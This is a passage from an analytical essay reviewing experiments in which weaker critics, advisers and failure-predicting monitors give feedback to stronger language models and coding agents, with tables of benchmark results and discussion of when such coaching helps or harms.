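The critic in the AIME test was clearly weaker than the performer, since it solved only 40% of the problems alone. But the performer gained just two problems out of 60 on AIME and about three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, so either improvement could easily be chance. The IFEval gain is too large to be easily explained by chance.

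However, the IFEval experiment compared a first answer with a revised one and did not include a revision without a critique, so any improvement may have come partly from revising alone. This seems especially likely on IFEval, because a model that has forgotten one of several instructions can notice this by rereading them.

Another part of the experiment suggests that the second attempt did matter. The researchers let the larger model try each IFEval question 16 times and counted the question as solved if any of the final answers was right. They then looked for a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and reused it for all 16 attempts. The model solved 88.0% of the questions with these harmful critiques, 90.8% with the usual ones and 77.8% with no revision, so nearly four-fifths of the gain survived the worst advice available. Some questions may have had no harmful critique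 to reuse, and a critique that spoils one answer could still improve another, so this is only a rough substitute for the missing comparison. (With a single attempt, the score with the "worst" critiques was 68.3%, also above the 61.6% without revision, but then there was only one critique to choose from.)

On GPQA Diamond, the score with 16 attempts rose from 83.8% to 90.4%, a much larger gain than with one attempt. But each question has four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A critic that only made the model change its answer more often would also raise this score.

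### What a second attempt is worth

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), five Llama models answered questions, summarised texts, held conversations, solved mathematics problems and wrote programs. Each model then revised its answers, either alone or with critiques from the smallest of the five, Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 10.

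| Performer | First answer | Revising alone | With untrained 7B critic | With trained 7B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.84 | 5.34 | 5.63 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.21 | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.93 | 5.59 | 5.94 | 6.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.44 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.82 | 6.78 | 6.54 | 7.21 |

Llama 3 70B, the strongest performer, had a final improvement of 1.39 points, of which 0.96 came from revising without a critique. The untrained critic made this model's revisions worse than they were with no critique. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B and helped the three Llama 2 models. By these ratings, though, the critic was only slightly weaker than Llama 2 70B, whose first answers scored 0.09 points higher than the critic's.

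GPT-4's ratings are judgments, so Yu and colleagues also used tests with known answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the performers' average accuracy was 17.1% at first, 22.9% after revising alone, 19.7% with the untrained critic and 24.2% with the trained one. On GPQA Diamond, revising alone did slightly better than revising with the trained critic (29.6% against 28.8%). The trained critic helped most on easier questions, such as school arithmetic, where accuracy was 54.4% after revising alone and 64.3% with the critic.

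Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied the content of the critique. The performer, Qwen3 8B, scored 72.3 out of 100 on a set of writing tasks. Revising with no critique added 0.97 points, and revising with a generic critique added 1.01. A trained critic's comments added 2.78 points when they were about the text being revised, but only 0.55 when they were about a different text. About a third of the 2.78-point gain therefore came from revising alone, and the rest depended on comments that fitted the text.

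This is the cleanest evidence that critics can contribute something specific. It does not show that weaker critics can do so, because the critic and the performer were the same size. But size alone did not make a good critic, since an untrained critic with 120B parameters added 1.49 points, little more than revision without a critique.

### Critics that learn from results

An AI critic rewarded for critiques that look good may not learn to write more useful ones. Players of the word game similarly preferred advice that contained more suggestions, although it worked no better. Yu and colleagues trained some critics on another model's opinion of which of two critiques was better. Llama 3 70B scored 6.67 with the 7B critic trained this way, compared with 6.78 alone. Human judges preferred this critic's critiques to those of the untrained critic, but both led to about equally good revisions.

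Kim and colleagues found something similar when they replaced small untrained critics with larger ones. A judge model rated the larger critics' comments more highly, but the performers' revisions hardly improved. Using a larger performer had a bigger effect, because larger models followed the same critique more closely and gained more from it.

The alternative is to score a critique by whether it leads to better answers. In Yu and colleagues' main method, the critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the performer revises the answer five times in response to each. A judge model compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order. A critique's score is the average over its ten comparisons, with a win for the revision counting as one point and a tie as half, so seven wins, two ties and one loss give 0.8. Training then makes the critic more likely to write high-scoring critiques.

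The judge had 72B parameters, so the small critic might have been learning from a much better model. To test this, Yu and colleagues had an 8B critic judge the revisions itself. Performers averaged 6.33 before training and 6.62 with this critic, the same as with the critic that had learned from the large judge. A critic can apparently improve by learning which of its comments are followed by better work, even when it is the only judge of that work. This fits the earlier finding that weak models can recognise better answers than they can write.

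For computer programs, tests can replace the judge. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 32B critic in two stages. They first gave the model test results and had it write critiques, then trained it to produce the same critiques without the results. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote many critiques and training made it more likely to produce those that led to a revised program that passed its tests.

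The second stage was essential. When an untrained critic commented on programs by another copy of the same model, the performer broke 23% of the programs that had been correct. That share rose to 38% after the first stage of training and fell to 11% after the second. The model seems to have learned to criticise confidently by copying well-informed critiques, but to have learned when to leave a program alone only from the results.

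Xie and colleagues then had the critic review programs written by GPT-4o, which had not been used to train the critic. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4o alone solved 20.6%, while the model from which the critic was trained solved 7.9%. The recovery and disruption rates below are calculated from the shares of programs that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

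| Critic of GPT-4o's programs | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.6% |
| Untrained 32B model | 4.4% | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o itself | 2.9% | 9.4% | 21.0% |
| Trained 32B model | 6.3% | 12.4% | 23.0% |

The untrained critic's break-even failure rate is 81%, just above GPT-4o's failure rate of 79%, so its advice did slightly more harm than good. Training lowered the break-even rate to 66%. GPT-4o got a second attempt with all three critics, so the extra attempt doesn't explain the difference between them. The trained critic's gain of 2.4 points is about four problems out of 165, although Xie and colleagues averaged the results over five runs. After five rounds of criticism and revision, GPT-4o solved 25.5% of the problems with the trained critic and 19.5% with the untrained one.

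On an easier test, where GPT-4o failed only 22% of the time, the trained critic caused it to spoil only 0.5% of its correct programs, and its score rose by 0.2 points. If the earlier rates had held, its score would have fallen by about eight points. The critic had learned to be selective, which avoided harm but left almost no benefit. On a third test, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%). The critic's original model was about as good as GPT-4o on both the easier test and LiveCodeBench, so only the CodeContests result concerns a clearly weaker critic.

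Xie and colleagues also state that an untrained critic typically makes a more capable performer worse, but their evidence is weak. They tried three pairs with a smaller critic. One performer solved 9% fewer problems, one solved the same number and one solved 30% more. The percentages suggest that each performer had solved only about ten problems beforehand, in which case the 9% loss is a single problem.

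### Training the larger model to manage without a critic

Criticising every answer takes time, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also describes a way to build the benefit into the larger model. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The larger model answers every training question eight times, the small model criticises each answer, and the larger model revises it.
2. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
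3. They take two copies of the larger model, one of which has read the critique, and compare their predictions for each successive piece of the original answer. Training moves the copy without the critique towards the predictions of the copy with it.

The method measures how much the two copies' predictions differ by adding up p × log(p/q) over the possible next pieces of text, where p is a piece's probability without the critique and q is its probability with it. If the copy without the critique gives "therefore" a probability of 90% and "but" 10%, while the copy that has read the critique gives each 50%, the sum is about 0.37. It would be zero if the two copies gave identical probabilities. The method makes this comparison at every point in the answer, so the model gets far more detailed guidance than it would from a single mark for the whole answer.

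The larger model's accuracy on IFEval, now measured without the critic, rose from 61.6% to 68.7% by the end of training. On 121 science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the last of the ten rounds. The paper emphasises the peak, but the highest of ten noisy scores will usually be above the model's true ability, and the final gain amounts to about one question.

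The second step also weakens the case for using this method to supervise models on tasks nobody can judge. The filter relies on someone knowing which revised answers are correct, and a weak supervisor of a superhuman model would not. Where correct answers are available, developers could also use them to train the larger model directly, so the method would need to outperform direct training to show that the critiques are useful.

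Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, relied more openly on correct answers. When a model fails every attempt at a problem, their method, first released in 2025, adds revised solutions to its training. In one experiment, a weaker model wrote the revisions. It was the same size as the performer (8B) but lacked its later training, and Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct final answer before it revised each solution. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, did not give their critics the answers and trained them only on whether a revision was preferable to the original.

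Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the performer's average on eight reasoning tests from 53.2% to 63.8%, and training that included the weaker model's revisions raised it to 65.6%. Part of this 1.8-point advantage probably comes from other changes to the training method, because ordinary reinforcement learning with some of those changes reached 64.5%. When the performer wrote its own revisions and could see the correct answers, the average was 66.3%. The weaker model could therefore pass on information from the answer key, but it was no better at this than the performer.

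A weak coach who can flag an error but cannot locate it may be of little use on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues tested a 7B model on problems it still could not solve after reinforcement learning. The model solved 7% of them when told that its solution was incorrect, and adding the correct final answer did not raise this figure. It solved 55% when given a step-by-step critique from another model.

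### An adviser that learns from the larger model's results

Many of the strongest models are available only as an online service, so users cannot change their weights. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left the larger model unchanged and trained a small one to write advice for it. The adviser reads a task and writes several pieces of advice. The larger model attempts the task with each piece, and each attempt receives a score. Reinforcement learning then makes the adviser more likely to write the kind of advice that led to higher scores.

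In one task, the larger model had to fill in a tax return, using the complete filing instructions, and work out how much the taxpayer owed or would get back. Asawa and colleagues let it make a first attempt before the adviser commented. They found that this worked better on complex tasks and gave some protection against bad advice.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time by itself. Advice from a small model lowered its accuracy to 52.0% before the small model was trained as an adviser, and raised it to 76.8% afterwards. GPT-4.1 mini had a second attempt in both cases, so trying again cannot explain the 24.8-point difference. Asawa and colleagues also tried GEPA, which searches for one prompt to use on every case, but accuracy reached only 58.4%.

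The trained adviser then helped GPT-5.2, a much stronger model it had never worked with. Accuracy rose 18.4 percentage points, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The 27.4% improvement given in the abstract is the same gain relative to the starting accuracy. The starting figure comes from a single attempt, so in this case the chance to revise could account for some of the gain.

Asawa and colleagues trained the adviser on 75 tax cases and tested it on 25, all from the easiest level of the test. The 18.4-point gain amounts to between four and five more correct returns. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cases, so they must be averages over repeated runs. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but the result could still be skewed if the 25 cases were unusual.

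It is also unclear how weak the tax adviser was. Many of the advisers in the study had 7B parameters, but Asawa and colleagues chose a stronger one for taxes, and their comparisons do not include the adviser filling in returns by itself. GPT-5.2 was very likely better at the task because it is larger, but the adviser had practised on 75 similar returns and may have become good at them.

The second task was translating Kalamang, a language with very little written text, into English. The score measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference version. A human expert scored 51.6. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone, 33.2 with an untrained adviser and 45.8 with a trained one, a gain of 12.7 points. The same trained adviser improved GPT-5 by only 1.6 points, from 46.2 to 47.8. GPT-5 was already close to the human expert, so it had much less room to improve. With 50 test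 sentences, this small gain is only just statistically significant.

For software, the aim was to help a model fix problems in fewer steps. An untrained adviser cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of problems the model fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the adviser brought that share back to 61.2%, with an average of 14.4 steps. When the trained adviser was used with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro, the average fell 17%, from 31.7 steps to 26.3, with no loss of success. The abstract gives the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro as 24.6%, but that figure matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

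Asawa and colleagues kept the cost of these gains reasonable by training the advisers with cheap models. Training an adviser on 200 examples for 20 rounds, with eight pieces of advice per example, takes 32,000 attempts by the larger model. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model.

### What the adviser knew

The clearest results come from tasks where the adviser learned something that no amount of general ability could supply. In one, the larger model wrote book and film reviews for five named people, each of whom wanted a particular length. Matei wanted ten words and Alex wanted 1,000, but the model was not told this. If L is the length of the review and P is the preferred length, the score is:

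1 / (1 + |L − P| / P)

A review of exactly the right length scores 1, and a 20-word review for Matei scores 0.5. Before training, the adviser recommended 500 to 600 words for Matei, citing a made-up preference for detailed analysis. After training, it recommended eight to ten words. With the trained adviser, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.94, and GPT-5 also improved greatly. GPT-5 is a far better writer than a 7B model, but it had no way to find out what Matei liked.

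The adviser helped even when the larger model could have looked the information up. Asawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people and gave GPT-4o mini a list of everyone's preferences. The model scored 0.63 with the list, 0.62 without it and 0.85 with the adviser, which mentioned only the preference that mattered for the review being written.

The Kalamang adviser was trained on 200 sentences with reference translations, and much of what it learned was new to GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 seems to have learned most of it already. On competition mathematics problems, a 7B adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance even after 20 rounds of training. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the adviser had nothing to learn that the larger model had not already learned.

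The tax result is harder to explain, because GPT-5.2 had already been given all the rules. The adviser may have learned which steps models tend to get wrong. That knowledge would be more about the performer than about tax, and it would transfer from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.2 only if the two models made similar mistakes. But the adviser could also have learned to calculate tax correctly on this kind of return, in which case it was no longer a weaker coach. Testing the adviser alone would help distinguish these explanations.

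The software adviser probably had an advantage because it was familiar with the code. All 149 problems came from one program library, Tenacity, and the adviser had practised on some of them. Its early advice was a general plan with several headings. After training, it advised starting with a particular text search, which a stronger model could easily have run but did not always try. Critics that comment during long programming tasks can also get their knowledge from a stronger model. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce the training examples for its small critics.

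A small model that hasn't been trained to criticise has none of these sources. It has usually been trained on much the same kind of text as the larger model and learned less from it, so it can contribute little beyond a different point of view and a reason to recheck the work. A person who asks an AI model for a review knows how long the review should be and who will read it, and needs no training to tell the model.

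Asawa and colleagues also let the larger models decide when to consult the adviser, and the models rarely consulted it.

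## Critics that interrupt AI agents during a task

If a performer rarely asks for advice, the coach has to decide when to speak. This decision matters most with AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A critic that watches an agent can stop it from spending forty steps on a mistaken idea. But the critic has to judge unfinished work, and its comment affects every step that follows.

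*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes three ways to decide when the critic speaks: during a set window of steps, at random, or whenever the agent asks. It mostly uses the third, which needs no tuning, although the other two can work better in some settings.

### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict, after each step, whether an agent would eventually fail. The agents were Qwen3 8B and two larger models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The critic learned from 7,636 steps, each labelled only with whether the agent succeeded in the end.

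On new tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, which means there was a 94% chance that it rated a random case that ended in failure as riskier than a random case that ended in success. Guessing would give 50%.

The critic interrupted when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%. In one version, the system undid the agent's last step and let it try again. In the other, the system kept the step but warned the agent that it might fail and should reconsider. The critic never explained what was wrong. Each agent had 15 steps per task, and the critic could interrupt up to three times.

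The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has research tasks for an AI assistant, and ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home.

| Test | Agent | No critic | Step undone | Warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3 8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
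| GAIA | Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

MiniMax scored 26 points lower on HotPotQA when the system undid its steps, while the largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points. GLM's score did not fall when the system undid its steps, even though the critic interrupted it almost as often (2.5 times per task, against 2.8 for MiniMax). The agents differed mainly in how they reacted to the interruptions. MiniMax left 3.3% of the questions unanswered when it worked alone. That rose to 46.1% when the critic interrupted, because MiniMax kept retrying until it ran out of steps.

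Something similar happened when Qwen3 8B had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the correct answer immediately, but the critic objected. The agent then began a search, the critic objected again, and the agent ran out of steps before answering. Interruptions also led to correct answers on some questions. Asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first guessed Carter. After the critic interrupted, it looked up the answer and got it right.

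In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic interrupted Qwen three times on 78 of them, although Qwen failed only 42 when it worked alone. A critic with a high AUROC ranks risky cases above safe ones, but it can still raise far too many alarms. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because Qwen still scored only 54% at the best setting, three points below its score without a critic.

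The timing of the interruptions also mattered little. Qwen scored 51% when the critic chose the moments and 49% when the system interrupted just as often but at random. Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but the best of four had an AUROC of 0.93, no better than the small one. They think the critics needed more varied training data, since all of it came from two tests.

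The paper attributes the losses on HotPotQA to interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. If the losses are real, early interruptions cannot fully explain them, because Qwen scored only 53% when the critic had to wait until after step 5, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about five points. On ALFWorld, making the critic wait that long removed the benefit of its warnings.

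### Does the formula predict the result?

A pilot study on 50 ALFWorld tasks allows a check of the formula for when coaching helps. Qwen's failure rate without the critic (p) was 89%, the recovery rate (r) was 12% and the disruption rate (d) was 56%. The break-even failure rate is 56/(12 + 56), or 82%, so the critic should help. The expected change is:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

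This is a gain of 4.5 points, close to the pilot's best result of 4.7, as expected from a formula that only recombines the pilot's own results. The later experiment on 202 tasks, in which Qwen failed 94.2% of the time without the critic, is a harder test. With the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points there, but the best actual gain was 2.8. The pilot's rates correctly predicted that the critic would help but greatly overestimated the gain. The disruption rate was especially uncertain because Qwen completed only about one in nine pilot tasks without the critic.

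### The limit of perfect prediction

If the critic interrupted only when the agent was going to fail, the disruption rate would be zero and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this limit on HotPotQA by counting only the interruptions in runs that had failed without the critic.

| Agent | No critic | Perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
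| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

Even a critic that never raised a false alarm would add only four to eight percentage points to the success rate. Qwen failed 43% of the time and would gain 7.7 points, so interrupting it rescued about 18% of its failures.

The last column shows the score if the agent did every task twice without a critic and somebody always picked the better result. Qwen's 11-point gain implies that a second run succeeded on about 26% of the questions the first had failed, more than the interruptions rescued. A second run also rescued more than the interruptions did for GLM and MiniMax. Picking the better run and predicting perfectly both require a way to recognise the right answer.

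These figures also cast doubt on the recovery and disruption rates. Agents often fail a task once and succeed the next time, so some changes between a run with a critic and a run without one would have happened anyway. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses a better comparison. It compares how an agent does when it continues without help from a point partway through a task with how it does when it gets help at that same point.

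### Hard tasks and bad runs

A critic can predict failure well without detecting anything wrong in the agent's work. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. A predictor that always gives the first task a 10% risk of failure and the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But because it gives every run of the same task the same score, it doesn't distinguish the runs that fail from the runs that succeed within either task, where its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

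The same pattern appears in a larger set of about 80,000 runs by coding agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted whether each run would fail using only how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs, and reached an AUROC of 0.945. Several systems that read the agent's early steps scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at telling failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

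They did not test Vasudev and colleagues' critic, but task difficulty could explain why it predicted failure so well but chose when to interrupt little better than chance. Its AUROC for predicting failure came from only 21 test tasks, so recognising the hard ones would have raised it considerably.

Early warnings were also less accurate for stronger agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest model and slightly below 0.5 (chance) for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a strong agent's mistakes are hard to predict from its early steps. Predictions improved later in the task. For one group of weaker models, the AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten.

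*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three causes of failure that call for different responses. If the task is too hard for most models, stopping or asking a person is best. If the model is weak, a stronger one may help. Retrying with the same model is worthwhile only if the model is capable and had a bad run.

They illustrate the problem with a model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, nine in ten failures occur on hard tasks, where a second attempt works only 10% of the time. An alarm that responds to difficulty will go off mostly on hard tasks and miss the failures on easy ones, which a second attempt would probably fix.

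In one study of coding agents, task difficulty alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's work reached only about 0.62. These predictors added nothing measurable once the task's difficulty and the model's identity were known. Most were simple text classifiers that did not see the task description, so a better critic might do more. Bad runs were common enough to be worth finding, since in repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in results was between attempts by the same model at the same task.

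This distinction matters especially for weaker coaches, because a coach who only prompts or flags errors relies on the performer being able to do the task. Such a coach can rescue a bad run but can do little when the task is too hard for the performer.

### Restarting instead of interrupting

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried stopping runs that seemed likely to fail and starting new ones. A monitor with 0.6 billion parameters watched Qwen3.6 27B try to fix software problems and could raise an alarm only after the first 20 steps. At its less cautious setting, it stopped 39% of all runs, including 68% of those that would have failed. A monitor with 4 billion parameters did no better.

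When the agent restarted from scratch, its success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The published rates imply that, per 100 tasks, restarting turned about 4.6 failures into successes and about 4.4 successes into failures.

Wang and colleagues then gave the agent in the new run access to the code changes from the stopped one. The agent could inspect, apply or ignore them, and they told it that the changes were unverified. The success rate rose to 71.8%, with about 6.6 failures turned into successes and 1.4 successes turned into failures. More than half of the improvement over restarting from scratch therefore came from disrupting fewer runs that had been going well. The method used 44% more computation than letting each run finish.

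They also tested SWE-PRM, an existing critic that used Claude Sonnet 4 to give advice during the task. It raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5 9B by 4.2 points, from 48.2%, but lowered the success rate of Qwen3.6 27B by 3.2 points. We would expect this from the break-even formula if the critic keeps giving the same kind of advice after the performer has improved.

### One correction at a time

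*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for coding agents. Much of the critic's work is deciding whether to give advice and checking whether that advice worked. It reads a record of the agent's commands and their results but cannot run anything itself.

1. The critic usually reviews the record every five turns, or every ten on longer tasks. It also does so when the agent seems stuck, repeats itself, meets errors or says it has finished.
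2. It either lets the agent continue without comment or proposes one correction, with evidence, the change needed and a test for whether the problem is gone.
3. In a separate audit, the same model checks whether the evidence supports the correction and whether it is necessary. It can approve or reject the correction but not rewrite it.
4. The agent receives the correction and a request to fit it into its current plan, not start again.
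5. The critic follows up until the original test is met. It may revise its advice, but it cannot open a second correction while the first is unresolved.

Agents that follow advice don't always solve the problem. The agents Qwen3.5 9B and Muse Glimmer 30B edited their code soon after a correction about equally often. But Muse eventually resolved most of its problems, while Qwen resolved only about half of its problems in two common categories.

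In one task, the agent looked for a particular piece of code by running eight searches with an option its search tool did not support. It had hidden the error messages, so each search appeared to find nothing. The critic pointed this out and suggested a command that would work. The agent found the code on its next turn and went on to solve the task, which it had failed in all three attempts without the critic. It had been looking for the right thing, so its main mistake was not noticing a problem that was plain in the record.

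### Silence and auditing

In nearly all settings, fewer than a third of Opera's reviews led to a proposed correction. Most language models intervene more readily. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared people and language models watching a student work through brain teasers, and found that people stepped in much less often and much later than the models did. Robert Osteen also watched Gawande's whole operation before commenting, even though a surgeon can hardly undo a step.

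The benefit of auditing is easier to measure because Mei and colleagues ran Opera without it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.8 27B solved with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic.

| Test | No critic | Opera | Opera without audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 75.3 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSWE | 32.4 | 41.3 | 36.9 |

On Terminal-Bench, removing the audits cut the gain from 7.9 points to 2.6. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro was too small to distinguish from chance. The same model proposed and audited the corrections, so the auditor was no more capable than the critic, but it had the easier job of deciding whether a specific claim was justified. The experiment also removed the audit used to determine when a problem is resolved, so some of the loss may come from closing corrections too early.

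### A coach that knows no more than the performer

GPT-5.6 Sol was stronger than all four agents in the study, so those gains are little evidence of what weaker coaches can do. The more relevant experiments used the agent's own model as the critic. On DeepSWE, a set of long and difficult programming tasks, this raised the success rates of Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash by 6.2 points each. For Qwen, that is about 70% of its gain with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

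The critic had no knowledge that the agent lacked, so the improvement must have come from using the same ability differently. The agent has to choose its next action, while the critic only has to check whether something has gone wrong. However, the critic used extra computation that Mei and colleagues did not give the agent when it worked alone, so some of the 6.2 points might have come from a second attempt or more reasoning time.

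Opera's rules let only about a third of the corrections that models proposed for their own work reach the agent. They most often blocked a correction because the critic had raised a new problem before the last one was resolved. This suggests that a less able critic can be useful if something else limits how often it interrupts.

Self-criticism helped little when the agent was weak. A model that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again as a critic. On the two tests where Qwen3.5 9B could solve any tasks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. It solved no DeepSWE tasks with any critic.

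Stronger agents also reacted more to GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections than weaker agents did. They solved more of the tasks they had never solved alone, but also failed more of the tasks they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act on advice more readily, even when they do not need it. If so, the disruption rate can rise as a performer improves, which is another reason a coach has to become more careful. Some of the rescues were probably luck, since an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail it three times in a row about a third of the time.

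### Small critics for large coding agents

*Steer, Don't Solve* provides the best evidence on critics much smaller than the agents they advise. Its critics had 4 or 8 billion parameters and commented every five or ten steps on the work of six larger agents. They named the type of error and suggested a direction, but did not write commands or code. The best of the trained critics for each agent raised that agent's success rate by 5.6 to 16.0 points.

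Some of the agents improved only with a trained critic. GPT-OSS 120B solved 20.4% of the problems alone, 16.8% with an untrained 8B critic and 34.8% with a trained critic of the same size. The untrained critic mostly told agents to run a test, whatever the problem was.

Some of the critics' knowledge came from their teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, which is stronger than the agents. The agents also failed at least 78% of the problems when working alone, so the critics had many more chances to turn a failure into a success than the reverse.

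Some of the help required no programming ability. GLM-4.7 Flash submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs without a critic. With the untrained 4B critic, it submitted one in 70%, and its success rate rose from 21.6% to 29.8%. Once agents had used 100 of their 150 steps, the system also told them how many remained and advised them to submit soon. A simple step counter could trigger this reminder, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

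When Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic and could give detailed instructions, Qwen3 32B solved 40.6% of the problems, compared with 26.8% when Opus had to keep its advice general. But in 23 of 50 tasks, agents copied more than 30% of the lines in the final solution directly from the critic's detailed advice. The critic was then doing part of the work itself, which a weaker coach could not have done. Small critics trained to give detailed instructions did slightly worse than those trained to give only general guidance.

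### Why Opera helped where simple warnings did not

Opera's critics were far more capable than Vasudev and colleagues' predictor, and they also did a different job. The predictor estimated whether the agent would fail, while the critics looked for specific faults that they could support with evidence. A critic can point to an unsupported search option without predicting whether the agent will succeed, so it does not have to distinguish a bad run from a hard task.

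A warning without an explanation also leaves the agent to guess what is wrong, and an agent that was right may abandon its answer. Explanations do not always help, though. Vasudev and colleagues had the agents write their own explanations of the critic's warnings. Qwen3 8B's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanations were based on the same unreliable warnings, and nobody checked them before the agents read them.

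The tasks also differed. An agent can answer a HotPotQA question correctly in its first step, before there is anything useful to observe. A programming task produces error messages and test results that the critic can use as partial ground truth. Coding agents also have more than the 15 steps that Vasudev and colleagues allowed, which gives them more chances to recover from bad advice.

Opera seemed to help even when its agent had fewer failures to correct. Qwen3.8 27B failed only 25% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks without a critic, a smaller share than Qwen3 8B failed on HotPotQA. At that failure rate, coaching helps only if the recovery rate is more than three times the disruption rate. Opera's average gain on this test was only four points on 100 tasks, but if the gain is real, its critic was much more selective than the simple warnings.

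Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without a critic before relying on it. A test of that size would have revealed the damage to MiniMax, but it would not reliably detect a small loss, since even 100 tasks with three runs each could only detect changes of about five points or more.

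## People who correct AI models in conversation

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who let a tool record their work. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. A language model classified the turns, so these shares are approximate. The study did not measure whether the corrections improved the code. To find out, researchers would have to compare the revisions a model makes after a correction with those it makes without one.

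### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They started with 500 difficult questions, many of them on programming, mathematics and logic, and good answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One version swapped a cause and its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one reversed a logical condition. For example, a flawed answer might drop the condition from a database command that should delete only inactive accounts, so that the command deletes every account.

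Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three complaints about each error, in the style of someone typing quickly on a phone. One explained how to fix the error, one pointed out what was wrong and one said only that something was wrong. For a reversed condition in a program, these might be "It should be True, not False", "Check your if statement" and "Nope".

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3 8B, then revised the flawed answers with and without a complaint. The table shows the percentage of errors fixed, as judged by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

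| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

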